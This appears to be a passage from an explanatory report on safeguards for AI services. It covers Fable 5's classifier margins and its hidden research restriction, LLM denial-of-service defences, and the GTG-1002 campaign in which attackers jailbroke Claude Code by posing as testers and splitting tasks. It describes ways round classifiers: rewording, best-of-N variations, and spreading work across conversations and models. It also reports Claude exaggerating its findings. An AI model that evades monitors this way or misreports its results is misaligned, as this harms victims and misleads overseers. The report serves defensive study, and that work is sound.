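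The line between high-risk and low-risk use can also move when a competitor releases a better model. Under the July rules, finding a vulnerability was high risk if other widely available models couldn't find it, and low risk if they could. That rule is awkward to apply because nobody knows how well hidden a flaw is until somebody finds it. Under Fable 5.1's simpler rule, the model may look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which are often all an attacker has.

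Any classifier misjudges some requests near the border between harmless and harmful, so Anthropic adds a safety margin by deliberately setting the classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless. If the classifier started blocking exactly where harm begins, any harmful request that it scored slightly too low would get through. A lower threshold catches those requests, but it also blocks harmless ones with similar scores. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the margin for Fable 5 as much larger than in any earlier launch. It covers a good part of the low-risk category and some benign requests.

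The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks. If somebody rewords a request so that it only just avoids the classifier, the answer probably still falls inside the margin and does little harm. Reaching the core harmful behaviour takes a much stronger jailbreak. A count of successful jailbreaks is therefore hard to interpret, since some only unlock things that the developer would have preferred to allow. Anthropic considered the bypass that led to the model's suspension in June to be of this minor kind, and the classifier it trained in response flagged more harmless coding requests.

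### Why a noisy signal calls for a mild response

A hypothetical service illustrates the downside of the margin. It handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

harmful requests flagged = 100 × 0.95 = 95

harmless requests flagged = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

share of flags that are right = 95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.94%

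Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. That is about the same share as in the first section's example, because this classifier's false positive rate is ten times lower but harmful requests are also ten times rarer. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 105,000.

For each harmful request it stops, the service also acts against about 105 harmless ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people who sent them. If the service bans an account at the first flag, and each flag comes from a different person, 105 innocent people lose their accounts. If it refuses the requests, they get no answer. If it uses a fallback, they get an answer from a model that was near the top of Anthropic's range. When the harmful request is for help in attacking a hospital, it is easy to justify giving 105 somewhat weaker answers,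 but much harder to justify closing 105 accounts, some of which may belong to hospitals.

The fallback keeps a flagged request from reaching the stronger model as reliably as a ban would, but a ban also stops the attacker from trying again from the same account. An operator can recover some of that protection by counting each account's flags. If false positives fell evenly on all users, a harmless user who sent 100 requests a day would be flagged about once every ten days, and the chance of three flags in one day would be below one in 6,000. Three flags in a day would therefore be a good reason for someone to review the account.

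False positives affect some professions more than others. A security engineer or a virologist may set off the classifier several times in a morning, while a novelist may never do so. Banning people after three flags would remove the professionals the service most wants to keep. Repeated flags are a reason to investigate, and an investigator can take the user's occupation into account.

A mild response also makes a wide safety margin practical. Suppose the service lowers its limit, and the classifier now catches 98 harmful requests instead of 95 but flags 0.3% of harmless ones. That adds 20,000 false positives, or nearly 7,000 for each additional harmful request caught. No service could ban users with that many false positives, but it might accept the same number of fallbacks if the three additional requests concerned biological weapons.

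Even a small error rate per request adds up over a long session. In the hypothetical service, where one harmless request in a thousand gets flagged, a session of 50 harmless requests has a 4.9% chance of at least one flag. Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, including justified flags. A programmer who works with the model all day could therefore trigger the fallback quite often without asking for anything dangerous.

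### The hidden restriction on AI research

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction that made its answers worse, without telling the user, when the system detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, and that researchers found it within hours.

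Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect 0.03% of traffic, and argued that enforcing it through guardrails would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. Hiding the restriction can make it harder to get around. Attackers who see a fallback know which wording failed and can keep changing the request until one works, but if they just get a worse answer without being told why, they may not realise that they need to try again.

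But innocent users don't realise it either. An engineer whom the classifier flags by mistake could spend days on a design without knowing that the system had deliberately weakened the advice behind it. A hidden false positive does more harm than a visible one, which spoils only one answer. AI researchers can't tell which answers belong to the 0.03%, so they have reason to doubt the other 99.97% too.

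Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the practice "appalling". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he wrote that the visible cyber and biology filters could be frustrating but were consistent with Anthropic's principles and within its rights. He saw the hidden restriction as the damaging part. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought "secret sabotage" strengthened the case of people who regard AI safety as a cover for monopoly.

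Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was allowing itself to use its best model for frontier AI research while weakening the model for others who tried to do the same. He expected this to increase the imbalance of power. An on-screen notice addresses Lambert's complaint about secrecy, but not Howard's objection.

By 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic had decided to make the restriction visible but not remove it. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The spokesperson also said that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers to respond to new threats. The statement Goldman quotes doesn't explain why visibility would lead to more false positives. A plausible reason is that people who can see when a classifier fires can learn to word their requests to avoid it,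 so the developer may have to widen the classifier to keep up.

The dispute suggests that milder responses aren't always better. For a single answer, a slightly worse reply from Fable 5 might have been better for a user than a switch to Opus 4.8. People still found the worse reply hardest to accept, because they couldn't notice it, work around it or report it as a mistake. Without those reports, the developer has to search its own traffic for false positives.

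### How Anthropic reduced the false positives

Biology had the widest safety margin at launch. Anthropic deliberately sent almost all biology questions to the weaker model, including questions about laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the release of the whole model by weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier.

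Useful biology can closely resemble dangerous biology. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, researchers isolated the components of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone who wants to build a weapon can present the work as similar research.

Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution (its written rulebook) to describe the permitted uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, then retrained the classifier to match. In Anthropic's own tests, the retrained classifier it announced on 7 August cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still led to a fallback, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

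The 85% fall may have come from the classifier getting better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, or from it letting more of both through. Anthropic describes the new classifier as better at subtle distinctions, and also as allowing many requests that used to fall inside the safety margin. Working out how much of the fall came from telling requests apart better would require the share of harmful requests the classifier missed before and after the change, which Anthropic did not publish with the August update. It reported only that it had verified that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

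Anthropic next reported a 60% reduction for cyber requests, with the release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September, but news reports differ on what fell. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports 60% fewer false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users. The second measure includes correct interventions, so it can also fall if the classifier misses more harmful requests. Axios also reports 85% fewer biology interventions. This is probably the August result again, since Anthropic states that Fable 5.1 launched with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

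Part of the September improvement came from the new rule on source code. Blocking a request to search a program's source for hidden flaws could have been correct in July, but the rules permitted such requests by September. This change may well have been the right decision, but it reduced blocks without making the classifier more accurate. The system card also reports fewer blocks on purely defensive coding, which Anthropic never meant to block. Fable 5.1 still blocked more of this work than Opus 5 did, because Anthropic had chosen a wider margin for the more capable model.

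Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division between a public model with strong guardrails and a second version for approved organisations. Early testing showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Combined with the earlier reductions, this would put cyber blocks at 16% of their level at launch (0.4 × 0.4) and biology blocks at 9% (0.15 × 0.6), but these are rough indications at best because Anthropic probably didn't measure every reduction in the same way.

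All of these percentages come from Anthropic. Le Goff, in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, points out that the 55% describes the company's own trials, not how likely a particular user's request is to trigger a fallback. He also mentions an independent evaluation in which a request for a plan to make an application more secure still went to Opus 4.8. This looks like a false positive, because Anthropic lists defensive configuration as a benign use.

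### Looking for the harmful requests that get through

False positives are easy to find because the people affected complain, but users who get answers to harmful requests have no reason to report them. In the hypothetical service, the classifier misses five harmful requests a day among the nearly 10 million it lets through. A reviewer checking those requests at random would have to read about two million, on average, to find one. The miss rate on real traffic is therefore very hard to measure, so developers use test sets and hired attackers instead.

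For cyber requests, Anthropic did publish measures of this kind. The Fable 5.1 system card charts the share of harmful examples that the classifiers flag in a test set covering the prohibited and high-risk categories. Anthropic says the classifiers fully saturate the test, meaning they reach the top of its scale. This is better evidence than the August update offered, but a saturated test can't reveal small weaknesses. For instance, a classifier that catches all of 300 examples could still miss up to 1% of similar requests. The examples are also Anthropic's own, and real attackers may ask for other things.

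Because attackers also adapt, Anthropic runs a separate test in which an automated attacker can send the guarded model up to 400 messages per task. The attacker is notified when a message triggers a block, and can then return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5 did. Blocks on harmless work fell over the same period, so this is some evidence that the drop didn't come from weaker protection, at least for the kinds of task tested.

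By Fable 5's launch, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. For Fable 5.1, the security firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

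Results from another firm, Trajectory Labs, are more relevant to the fallback. Its testers spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws, and reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers split the job into small requests that each looked defensive or educational, and hid the overall aim from Fable 5.1. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, and in each of the four a less capable model supplied the critical steps. A classifier that scores one conversation at a time is unlikely to recognise a plan spread over several conversations and two models.

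Anthropic expects that weaker models would do about as well in these tasks without help from Fable 5.1. If so, the testers gained nothing from the stronger model and the fallback worked. Giving the weaker model the same tasks alone, with the same amount of human effort, would test this.

A monitor that runs after each reply can look for risky requests that earlier checks missed in real traffic. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used since June. After Claude replies, the system adds a short instruction to record whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, the monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially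 harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

That rate is ten times the one in the hypothetical service, and at 10 million conversations a day it would produce about 100,000 false alarms daily. That would be intolerable if each alarm triggered a fallback, but it matters much less for a background monitor, because no user loses an answer and reviewers can start with the most urgent cases. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it isn't a miss rate for the classifiers that trigger the fallback. But Zhang and colleagues report that the monitor has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, and that Anthropic has used the findings to improve the other classifiers.

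## Limiting traffic when attackers try to exhaust the service

Some attackers try to make the service slow, unavailable or too expensive to run, rather than to get a harmful answer from it. Their requests may contain nothing that a classifier for harmful content would flag, so a circuit breaker has to act on load or cost. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used this kind of circuit breaker in January 2025, a week after it released its R1 model and while its free app was at the top of Apple's American app store.

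### DeepSeek's restriction on new users

DeepSeek (2025) first reported a problem on its status page at 21:33 China time on 27 January. Less than three hours later, it announced that it was limiting registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks" and that existing users could log in as usual. In the Chinese half of the notice, it said only that registration might be busy and that people should try again later.

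News reports differ on how strictly DeepSeek limited sign-ups. According to Quartz, DeepSeek at first restricted them to people with a mainland Chinese phone number. heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that DeepSeek switched registration off on 28 January. Existing users kept their accounts, but according to heise, they couldn't log in or use the API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests) at first, and the service was slow when it came back.

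DeepSeek had reopened sign-ups by about 6 February, the date of Jitterbit's *DeepSeek reopens new user sign-ups despite ongoing security concerns*, so the restriction lasted at most about nine days. DeepSeek marked the incident as resolved on 8 February. Minutes later it opened another for poor performance, which ran until 26 February (IsDown's *DeepSeek Web/API Degraded Performance* (2025)). The company also stopped selling API credit for nearly three weeks that month because it was short of computing capacity (Bloomberg's *DeepSeek reopens AI model access as China rivalry heats up* (2025)).

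It is unclear how much of the disruption came from attackers and how much from new users. Reuters (2025) noted that the outages of 27 January were DeepSeek's longest in about 90 days and coincided with the surge in its popularity. In its status log, DeepSeek mentioned a fix three times but never described the fault or the fix. Nor did it state there the limit at which it restricted registrations or the condition for lifting the restriction.

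Most of what outsiders know about the attacks on DeepSeek comes from two security companies. NSFocus, which sells protection against such attacks, detected floods of junk traffic aimed at the API on 25, 26 and 27 January, lasting 35 minutes on average. When DeepSeek moved to a new internet address on 28 January, the attackers quickly followed (TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks*, 2025). The other, XLab, dated the first attacks to 3 or 4 January and found many attempts to guess passwords (Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up*).

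The third flood that NSFocus detected began at 18:09 on 27 January. If it lasted the average 35 minutes, it ended nearly three hours before DeepSeek first reported a problem. Ordinary demand, or attacks that NSFocus didn't detect, probably contributed to the outage that evening.

Closing registration does little against a flood of junk traffic, because the sender doesn't need an account. It does reduce the number of people using the models, and DeepSeek could do this without working out which newcomers were attackers and which were just curious about the app. That helps a company that doesn't yet know what is overloading it.

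### Why a short request can be expensive

Junk traffic can overload any website, but language models are also vulnerable to short requests that produce long answers. A model processes the whole request in one pass but needs another pass for every token of the answer. An answer of 30,000 tokens takes roughly 100 times as much work to generate as one of 300, even if the two requests are equally short. Each answer also takes up memory on the graphics processor until it is finished, and the amount grows with every token.

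Attackers look for a short request that produces a very long answer. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) reports an early demonstration on Llama 2, an older Meta model, in which an attack raised the average answer from 128 tokens to 6,019. Today's reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they reply, so length alone is a poor sign of an attack.

Agents can use even more resources, because one message may set off a chain of tool calls and further model requests. Attackers can also exhaust a guardrail model instead of the model it protects. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes attacks that do this by keeping the guardrail stuck in its own reasoning.

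Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's survey includes "denial-of-wallet" attacks, which run up the victim's bill and can succeed without slowing the service. A small company that rents a model and pays by the token could go on serving its customers normally while an attacker spends its money.

### The controls

The simplest control is a limit on how many requests an account can send per minute. This stops crude floods, but it counts every request equally, whatever its size. Ten 500-token answers a minute total 5,000 tokens, while ten 32,768-token answers total 327,680. Attackers can also spread their requests over several accounts. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) points out that this gets around per-account limits, but not limits on an organisation, a payment method or the whole service.

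A token budget limits the amount of text processed. Nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be, so the service has to either reserve the maximum and give back what the answer doesn't use, or keep a running count and stop when the budget runs out. A spending budget limits cost in the same way. If a company rents its model, an attacker who uses up the month's budget also cuts off the company's own customers.

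An alarm on the rate of spending helps to prevent an attack from using up the budget. Suppose a company normally spends $20 an hour and has a monthly budget of $15,000. An attack that costs $1,000 an hour would use up the budget in 15 hours. An alarm set at $100 in any one hour would go off after about six minutes.

Time limits stop work that is stuck, such as an agent waiting for a tool that never responds. But they can make an overload worse if they are too short. If an answer that normally takes 40 seconds takes 80 during an attack, a 60-second limit cuts it off after the service has done most of the work. The user gets an incomplete answer or none, and probably tries again.

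Limits on tool calls need to cover the whole task. For example, each agent might be allowed to make ten tool calls and start three helpers, with each helper allowed to do the same, down to four levels below the first agent. One message could then lead to 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents and 1,210 tool calls without any agent exceeding its limit. A single allowance shared by all the agents prevents this.

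Separate queues keep one customer's requests from delaying everyone else's. The default software setup in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* takes requests in order of arrival and has all customers share one pool of memory, so one customer's long requests can delay the others. Giving each customer a fair turn weakens the attack, and so does letting a small request go ahead of one that is too big for the free memory.

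The last control is a breaker that rejects new users while the service continues to serve current ones. For example, a service that can write 100 answers at a time might stop admitting new users at 90 and keep the remaining places for people in the middle of a conversation. It admits new users again, a few at a time, once the number of answers in progress has stayed below 70 for five minutes. The gap between 90 and 70 keeps the breaker from switching on and off every few seconds. Rejecting a request immediately uses almost no computing power, whereas a long queue fills up as people give up waiting and send their requests again.

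This breaker protects the service from its callers, whereas the three-state pattern in ordinary software stops a program from calling a failing service. Its weakness is that it treats every existing user as legitimate, including an attacker who registered a week earlier.

### Ten requests a minute: the ThinkTrap experiment

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, tested how much harm an attacker could do while obeying a normal request limit. Their automated search tries short inputs and uses only the length of the answers to gradually find inputs that keep the model writing. On four of the eight models they tried, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, it found inputs whose answers reached the study's cap of 4,096 tokens, for about ten cents or less.

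They then sent 100 such requests, ten a minute, to a small model on a server with four consumer graphics cards. Each request kept the server busy for about four minutes. A standard formula for queues gives the number of answers it would be writing at the same time:

requests in progress = arrival rate × time each one takes = 10 per minute × 4 minutes = 40

The measurements fit this quite well. Waiting times rose steadily until about the fortieth request, then slightly more slowly as the first answers finished. They never levelled off, because each answer took longer when the server was writing more of them at once. After about 80 requests, or eight minutes, the server ran out of memory and many requests failed. Li and colleagues report that, at worst, response times rose a hundredfold and throughput (the number of tokens the server produces per second) fell to 1% of normal.

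These figures come from private servers. On commercial services, the researchers checked only that the attack produced long answers, since overloading somebody else's system would have been unethical. A large provider spreads its traffic over thousands of processors, so one account sending ten requests a minute would hardly affect it. The experiment is more worrying for a university or small company that runs its own model and relies on a request limit.

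Capping the length of answers didn't help much at any useful setting. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, the server slowed almost as badly as with no cap, and at 256 tokens it still slowed considerably. It remained stable at 128 tokens, but that is only about 100 English words.

Li and colleagues tested two other defences on a server with eight AI processors and a larger model. One checked each answer for repeated four-token sequences and ended the answer if any appeared too often. The service still collapsed after several dozen attack requests, because the long answers repeated ideas in different words. Checking every answer also reduced throughput even before the attack had done any damage.

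The other defence, resource-aware scheduling, applies the same limit to every request, so it doesn't need to recognise attacks. After a request generates 1,024 tokens, the scheduler pauses it, saves its state and sends it to the back of the queue. A 500-token answer finishes in its first turn, while an endless one gets a turn now and then but no longer holds up every request behind it. This kept the service running against a single attacker.

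Li and colleagues found that this protection significantly slowed tasks that had good reasons for long answers. A mathematical proof of 8,000 tokens, for example, needs eight turns, so it goes back to the queue seven times, and each wait grows with the number of other requests. Their paper is also inconsistent about what happens at the limit. In one passage the answer pauses, and in another it ends, which would leave the user with an incomplete proof.

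Li and colleagues acknowledge another gap in scheduling by request. If several attackers send long requests at once, those requests fill the queue and ordinary users wait behind them. Giving each customer an equal share, however many requests they have open, would help as long as attackers can't easily get more accounts.

### Learning from each missed attack: the SHIELD experiment

A scheduler limits the damage from a resource-heavy request but does not learn from it. *SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) tries to recognise such requests before the model starts on them, using a store of known attacks that grows after each failure.

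The detector has three stages and blocks a request as soon as it fails one. The first stage turns the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares it with stored attacks, and rejects the request if the cosine similarity is above 0.6. The second looks for pieces of known attack text hidden inside a longer, harmless-looking request. In the third, a language model reads the request together with the most similar stored examples and judges whether it is meant to waste computing power.

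If an attack gets through and the model produces far too much text, the system starts something like a small automatic post-incident review, which doesn't require retraining any model. An agent tests parts of the request on an isolated copy of the model until it finds the smallest part that causes the problem, and adds that part to the store. If the attack is of a new type, the agent also writes a description of how to recognise it. Another agent then tests new instructions for the third stage and keeps those that detect the most attacks.

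Sivaroopan and colleagues compared the detector with two simpler ones on Llama 2. A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds improbable, such as strings of random words. A harm filter asks a language model for a judgement without showing it examples. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks caught):

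F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Attack | Kind of text | Perplexity filter | Harm filter | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | Fluent | 36.5 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
| GCG-DoS | Meaningless | 96.1 | 96.9 | 99.9 |
| EOGen | Mixed | 95.8 | 81.3 | 95.3 |
| RL-GOAL | Meaningless | 99.2 | 93.7 | 99.6 |

The clearest gain is on fluent attacks, which a perplexity filter has trouble telling apart from ordinary writing. The much simpler filter did slightly better on EOGen, although the paper claims the highest score throughout. F1 scores also depend on how common attacks are in the test, and attacks are usually far rarer in real traffic.

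The tenfold time saving that Sivaroopan and colleagues report applies only to requests that are rejected early. The first stage takes 97 milliseconds, the second 63 and the third 1,600, and the first two catch more attacks as the store grows. A harmless request has to pass all three stages, so if they run one after another, an ordinary user waits about 1.8 seconds before the model starts to answer. The saving still matters during an attack, when most of the requests may be malicious.

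A threshold below 0.6 would stop more attacks at the lightweight first stage, but also more harmless requests, such as those that ask for a very long and detailed answer. Sivaroopan and colleagues chose a cautious value that produced no false positives in a set of 100 prompts. Even if all 100 had been harmless, that result would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3%, or 30,000 rejections per million harmless requests. They also picked the value using one type of attack on one model, and advise against letting the system lower it without human supervision.

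Attackers could also target the third stage, since it is itself a language model. Sivaroopan and colleagues suggest giving it a very small token budget, which is practical because the stage only has to deliver a verdict. If it hits the limit, the system can treat the request as suspicious and hold it for a person to examine.

A store of known attacks may not carry over well to other models. Li and colleagues found that requests tailored to one model mostly failed on others, even within the same family, but often worked on models fine-tuned on the same data. A shared store would therefore be most useful to operators of closely related models.

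### Tripping a breaker on purpose

Attackers who want to stop a service can use any mechanism that stops it. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) studies an attacker who inserts text into another person's requests so that a safety filter wrongly rejects them. The attacker can do this by altering a prompt template, the ready-made text that an application wraps around whatever the user types. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes how users of an altered template get repeated refusals without knowing why.

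A wider breaker gives the attacker more for the same effort. Take the earlier example of a breaker that trips at 20 flagged outputs a minute above normal, and suppose it shuts down the service for everybody. The number of accounts an attacker needs is

accounts needed = trip limit / most that one account can add to the count

If a breaker trips at 20 flagged requests a minute and each account can send ten, an attacker needs only two accounts to trip it. If the breaker counts each account at most once a minute, the attacker needs 20. A large real attack would still trip it, but a single user with many flags would not. Those flags should instead trip a separate breaker that covers only that user's account.

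Attackers gain little from tripping a circuit breaker that cuts off only their own accounts. The separate customer records that Gao and colleagues tested work this way. Limiting each user's tokens or memory does the same for attacks that try to overload the service.

The altered template is an exception, because the flags count against the victim's account and suspending it would complete the attack. If the log records which template or document contributed to each request, the operator can see that hundreds of unrelated users share a template, and block the template instead.

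Per-user limits also depend on how hard it is to create extra accounts. Where registration is free and instant, an attacker who needs 20 accounts can create them. Restricting registration, as DeepSeek did, makes that harder, but it also shuts out genuine newcomers. If the attackers wanted to keep DeepSeek from gaining users in the week it became famous, the restriction helped them.

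## Banning accounts and keeping records: the 2025 espionage campaign against Claude

An attacker can divide a job into tasks that each look harmless, so a classifier is unlikely to flag any single request. Only the pattern across many requests reveals the attack, so the obvious response is to ban the account that sent them. Anthropic dealt with an attack of this kind in September 2025, when a group it named GTG-1002 used Claude to break into companies and government agencies.

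### The campaign and how Anthropic found it

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign against about 30 targets, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group behind them.

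The attackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software. They built a program around it that gave tasks to several copies of Claude at once and tracked the results. They got past the guardrails by posing as employees of a security firm testing its clients' defences, and by giving Claude small technical tasks without the context that would have revealed their purpose.

People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing an exploit for it, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. Some of that work was useless, because Claude exaggerated its findings and claimed to have passwords that didn't work.

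Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and says only that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. By then, the deception had worked for long enough to get the campaign going. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic originally put the rate at thousands per second in its summary post and corrected it the next day. At the corrected rate, speed alone would be weak grounds for tripping a circuit breaker, because plenty of legitimate software sends several requests per second.

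During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Early bans limit the damage but warn the attackers, who may move to accounts that investigators haven't found. Waiting gives investigators a fuller picture but lets the break-ins continue. Anthropic didn't explain how it weighed these considerations, but early bans seem right when somebody is copying data out of government agencies.

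A ban stops the attackers from using Claude, but it doesn't remove them from the victims' networks. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude created a hidden user account in a victim's system so that the attackers could return. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams. Notifying the victims was part of the containment because only they could close such accounts and change the stolen passwords.

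### What Anthropic changed, and what outsiders could not check

Anthropic says it improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and expanded its detection to cover new patterns. It was also prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks early and working on ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts. It published no measurements of these changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the new detection would have caught GTG-1002 sooner.

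Most of the criticism concerned the lack of technical detail. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or file names that other organisations can search for in their own systems. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, he wrote, "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." He also thought existing tools could detect the techniques the report described.

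Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. This helps those organisations without telling the attackers what gave them away, but smaller potential victims outside this group don't receive the indicators.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but asked for more detail about how it worked, including which tasks AI had actually sped up, how often people had to step in and where the model had made things up. Without prompts, code samples and examples of failures, she argued, defenders would find it harder to learn from the case. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief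 AI scientist, dismissed the affair. He told a worried US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour established companies, were manipulating him.

Beaumont and Easterly mainly asked for information about the attack. A post-incident review also needs a timeline of the response, and Anthropic published only part of one. It gave the month of detection and the length of the investigation, but not the number of accounts or the dates of the first malicious request and the first flag. Without those dates, nobody outside the company can work out how long the attack ran unnoticed or whether an early warning went unread.

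### Why the account is the right scope

Scanning a network, testing a password and sorting the contents of a database are routine tasks for a security team. Blocking every such request would have stopped both GTG-1002 and the real penetration testers it was imitating. Withdrawing Claude Code would have cut off every programmer who used it. Banning the accounts stopped the attackers with much less disruption to everyone else.

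An account's history can contain evidence that a single request lacks. A security tester normally has permission from one client at a time, so an account that probes a bank, a chemical manufacturer and a ministry in the same week is suspicious. Anthropic also noticed that Claude was reading far more data than it wrote, which suggested it was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

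Jailbreak attempts can also leave a pattern. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. A classifier that checks each variation separately may block 299 of them and miss the 300th, but a monitor with a record of the earlier attempts can suspend the account before that last one is sent.

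If attackers spread the work over several accounts, the monitor has to link the accounts to detect the pattern. A shared payment method, the same unusual software, or the same stolen password in two conversations can link them. Each of these can also mislead, since colleagues share payment cards and popular tools, so it is safer to require more than one.

### How flags add up

The simplest account-level rule, such as a review after three flags in a day, counts every flag equally. A more careful rule gives serious flags more weight and old flags less. In this hypothetical version, a flag loses half its value every week:

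account score = Σ severity × 0.5^(age in days / 7), summed over all flags

Suppose a minor flag has a severity of 1, a serious one has a severity of 3, and a score of 3 sends the account to a reviewer, so one serious flag is enough. An account that gets a minor flag every day reaches the limit on the fourth day, but one that gets a minor flag every week never rises above 2. An attacker could therefore stay below the limit by working slowly. Letting flags fade more slowly would make this harder, but it would also require keeping records longer.

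It may seem safe to let the three-flag rule ban people automatically, since the earlier example put a harmless user's chance of reaching it below one in 6,000. That user sends 100 requests in a day, each with a 0.1% chance of a false flag. If the flags are independent, the chance of three or more is roughly the number of ways to choose three requests out of 100, multiplied by the chance that all three get flagged:

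chance of three or more flags ≈ 161,700 × 0.001³ ≈ 0.016%

This estimate counts a user with four flags more than once. The exact figure is 0.015%, so about 15 in 100,000 such users would reach three flags each day.

The figure is far too low for a security researcher, because the 0.1% is only an average over all users. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 users are security researchers with a 5% chance of a false flag per request, and the other 99,000 have a chance of about 0.05%. The average is still about 0.1%, but each researcher has an 88% chance of getting three or more flags in a day, so about 882 researchers and two other users reach the limit.

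Even one researcher's flags aren't independent. Someone debugging an exploit stays on the same subject for many messages, and whatever set off the classifier is usually still in the conversation. If each message after a first flag has a 50% chance of being flagged, the researcher has a 69% chance of reaching three flags in total within the next four messages. Counting flagged conversations instead of flagged messages would reduce this effect, but an attacker could then do more within a single conversation.

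A person should therefore review the account before a ban, though a temporary suspension could perhaps come first when an attack is clearly in progress. The reviewer can't decide from the user's explanation, because GTG-1002 gave the same one an honest tester would. Better evidence comes from outside the conversation, such as proof that the user's company exists and that the owner of the target system agreed to the test.

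The reviewer also needs access to private conversations, and that access needs safeguards. Under Anthropic's rules for its most capable models, employees can't read stored business conversations by default. If the automated systems raise a flag, a small group of approved reviewers can get restricted access, and a log they can't alter records each use.

### Attackers who come back

A banned attacker can open another account with a new email address and payment card. Identity checks make this more expensive, but a state intelligence service can afford front companies and false documents. It can also switch to another model. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she found it odd that a Chinese state group used Claude when it could have used a private model that no American company was watching.

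An attacker may also use somebody else's account. Software usually identifies itself to a model with a key, a long password that works for anyone who has it. Anthropic has seen misuse through stolen business credentials. Banning the account would punish the victim, whereas cancelling the stolen key and issuing a new one locks out the thief and lets the customer carry on. The operator first has to notice the theft, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that this is hard because each request made with a stolen key looks ordinary.

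Banning an attacker is also harder when customers reach the model through a cloud reseller or a product built on it, because the developer may see thousands of customers as one account. Banning that account cuts off all of them, but leaving it open lets the attacker continue. The reseller or product company has to either find and ban the attacker itself or give the developer a separate identifier for each customer so that the developer can do it.

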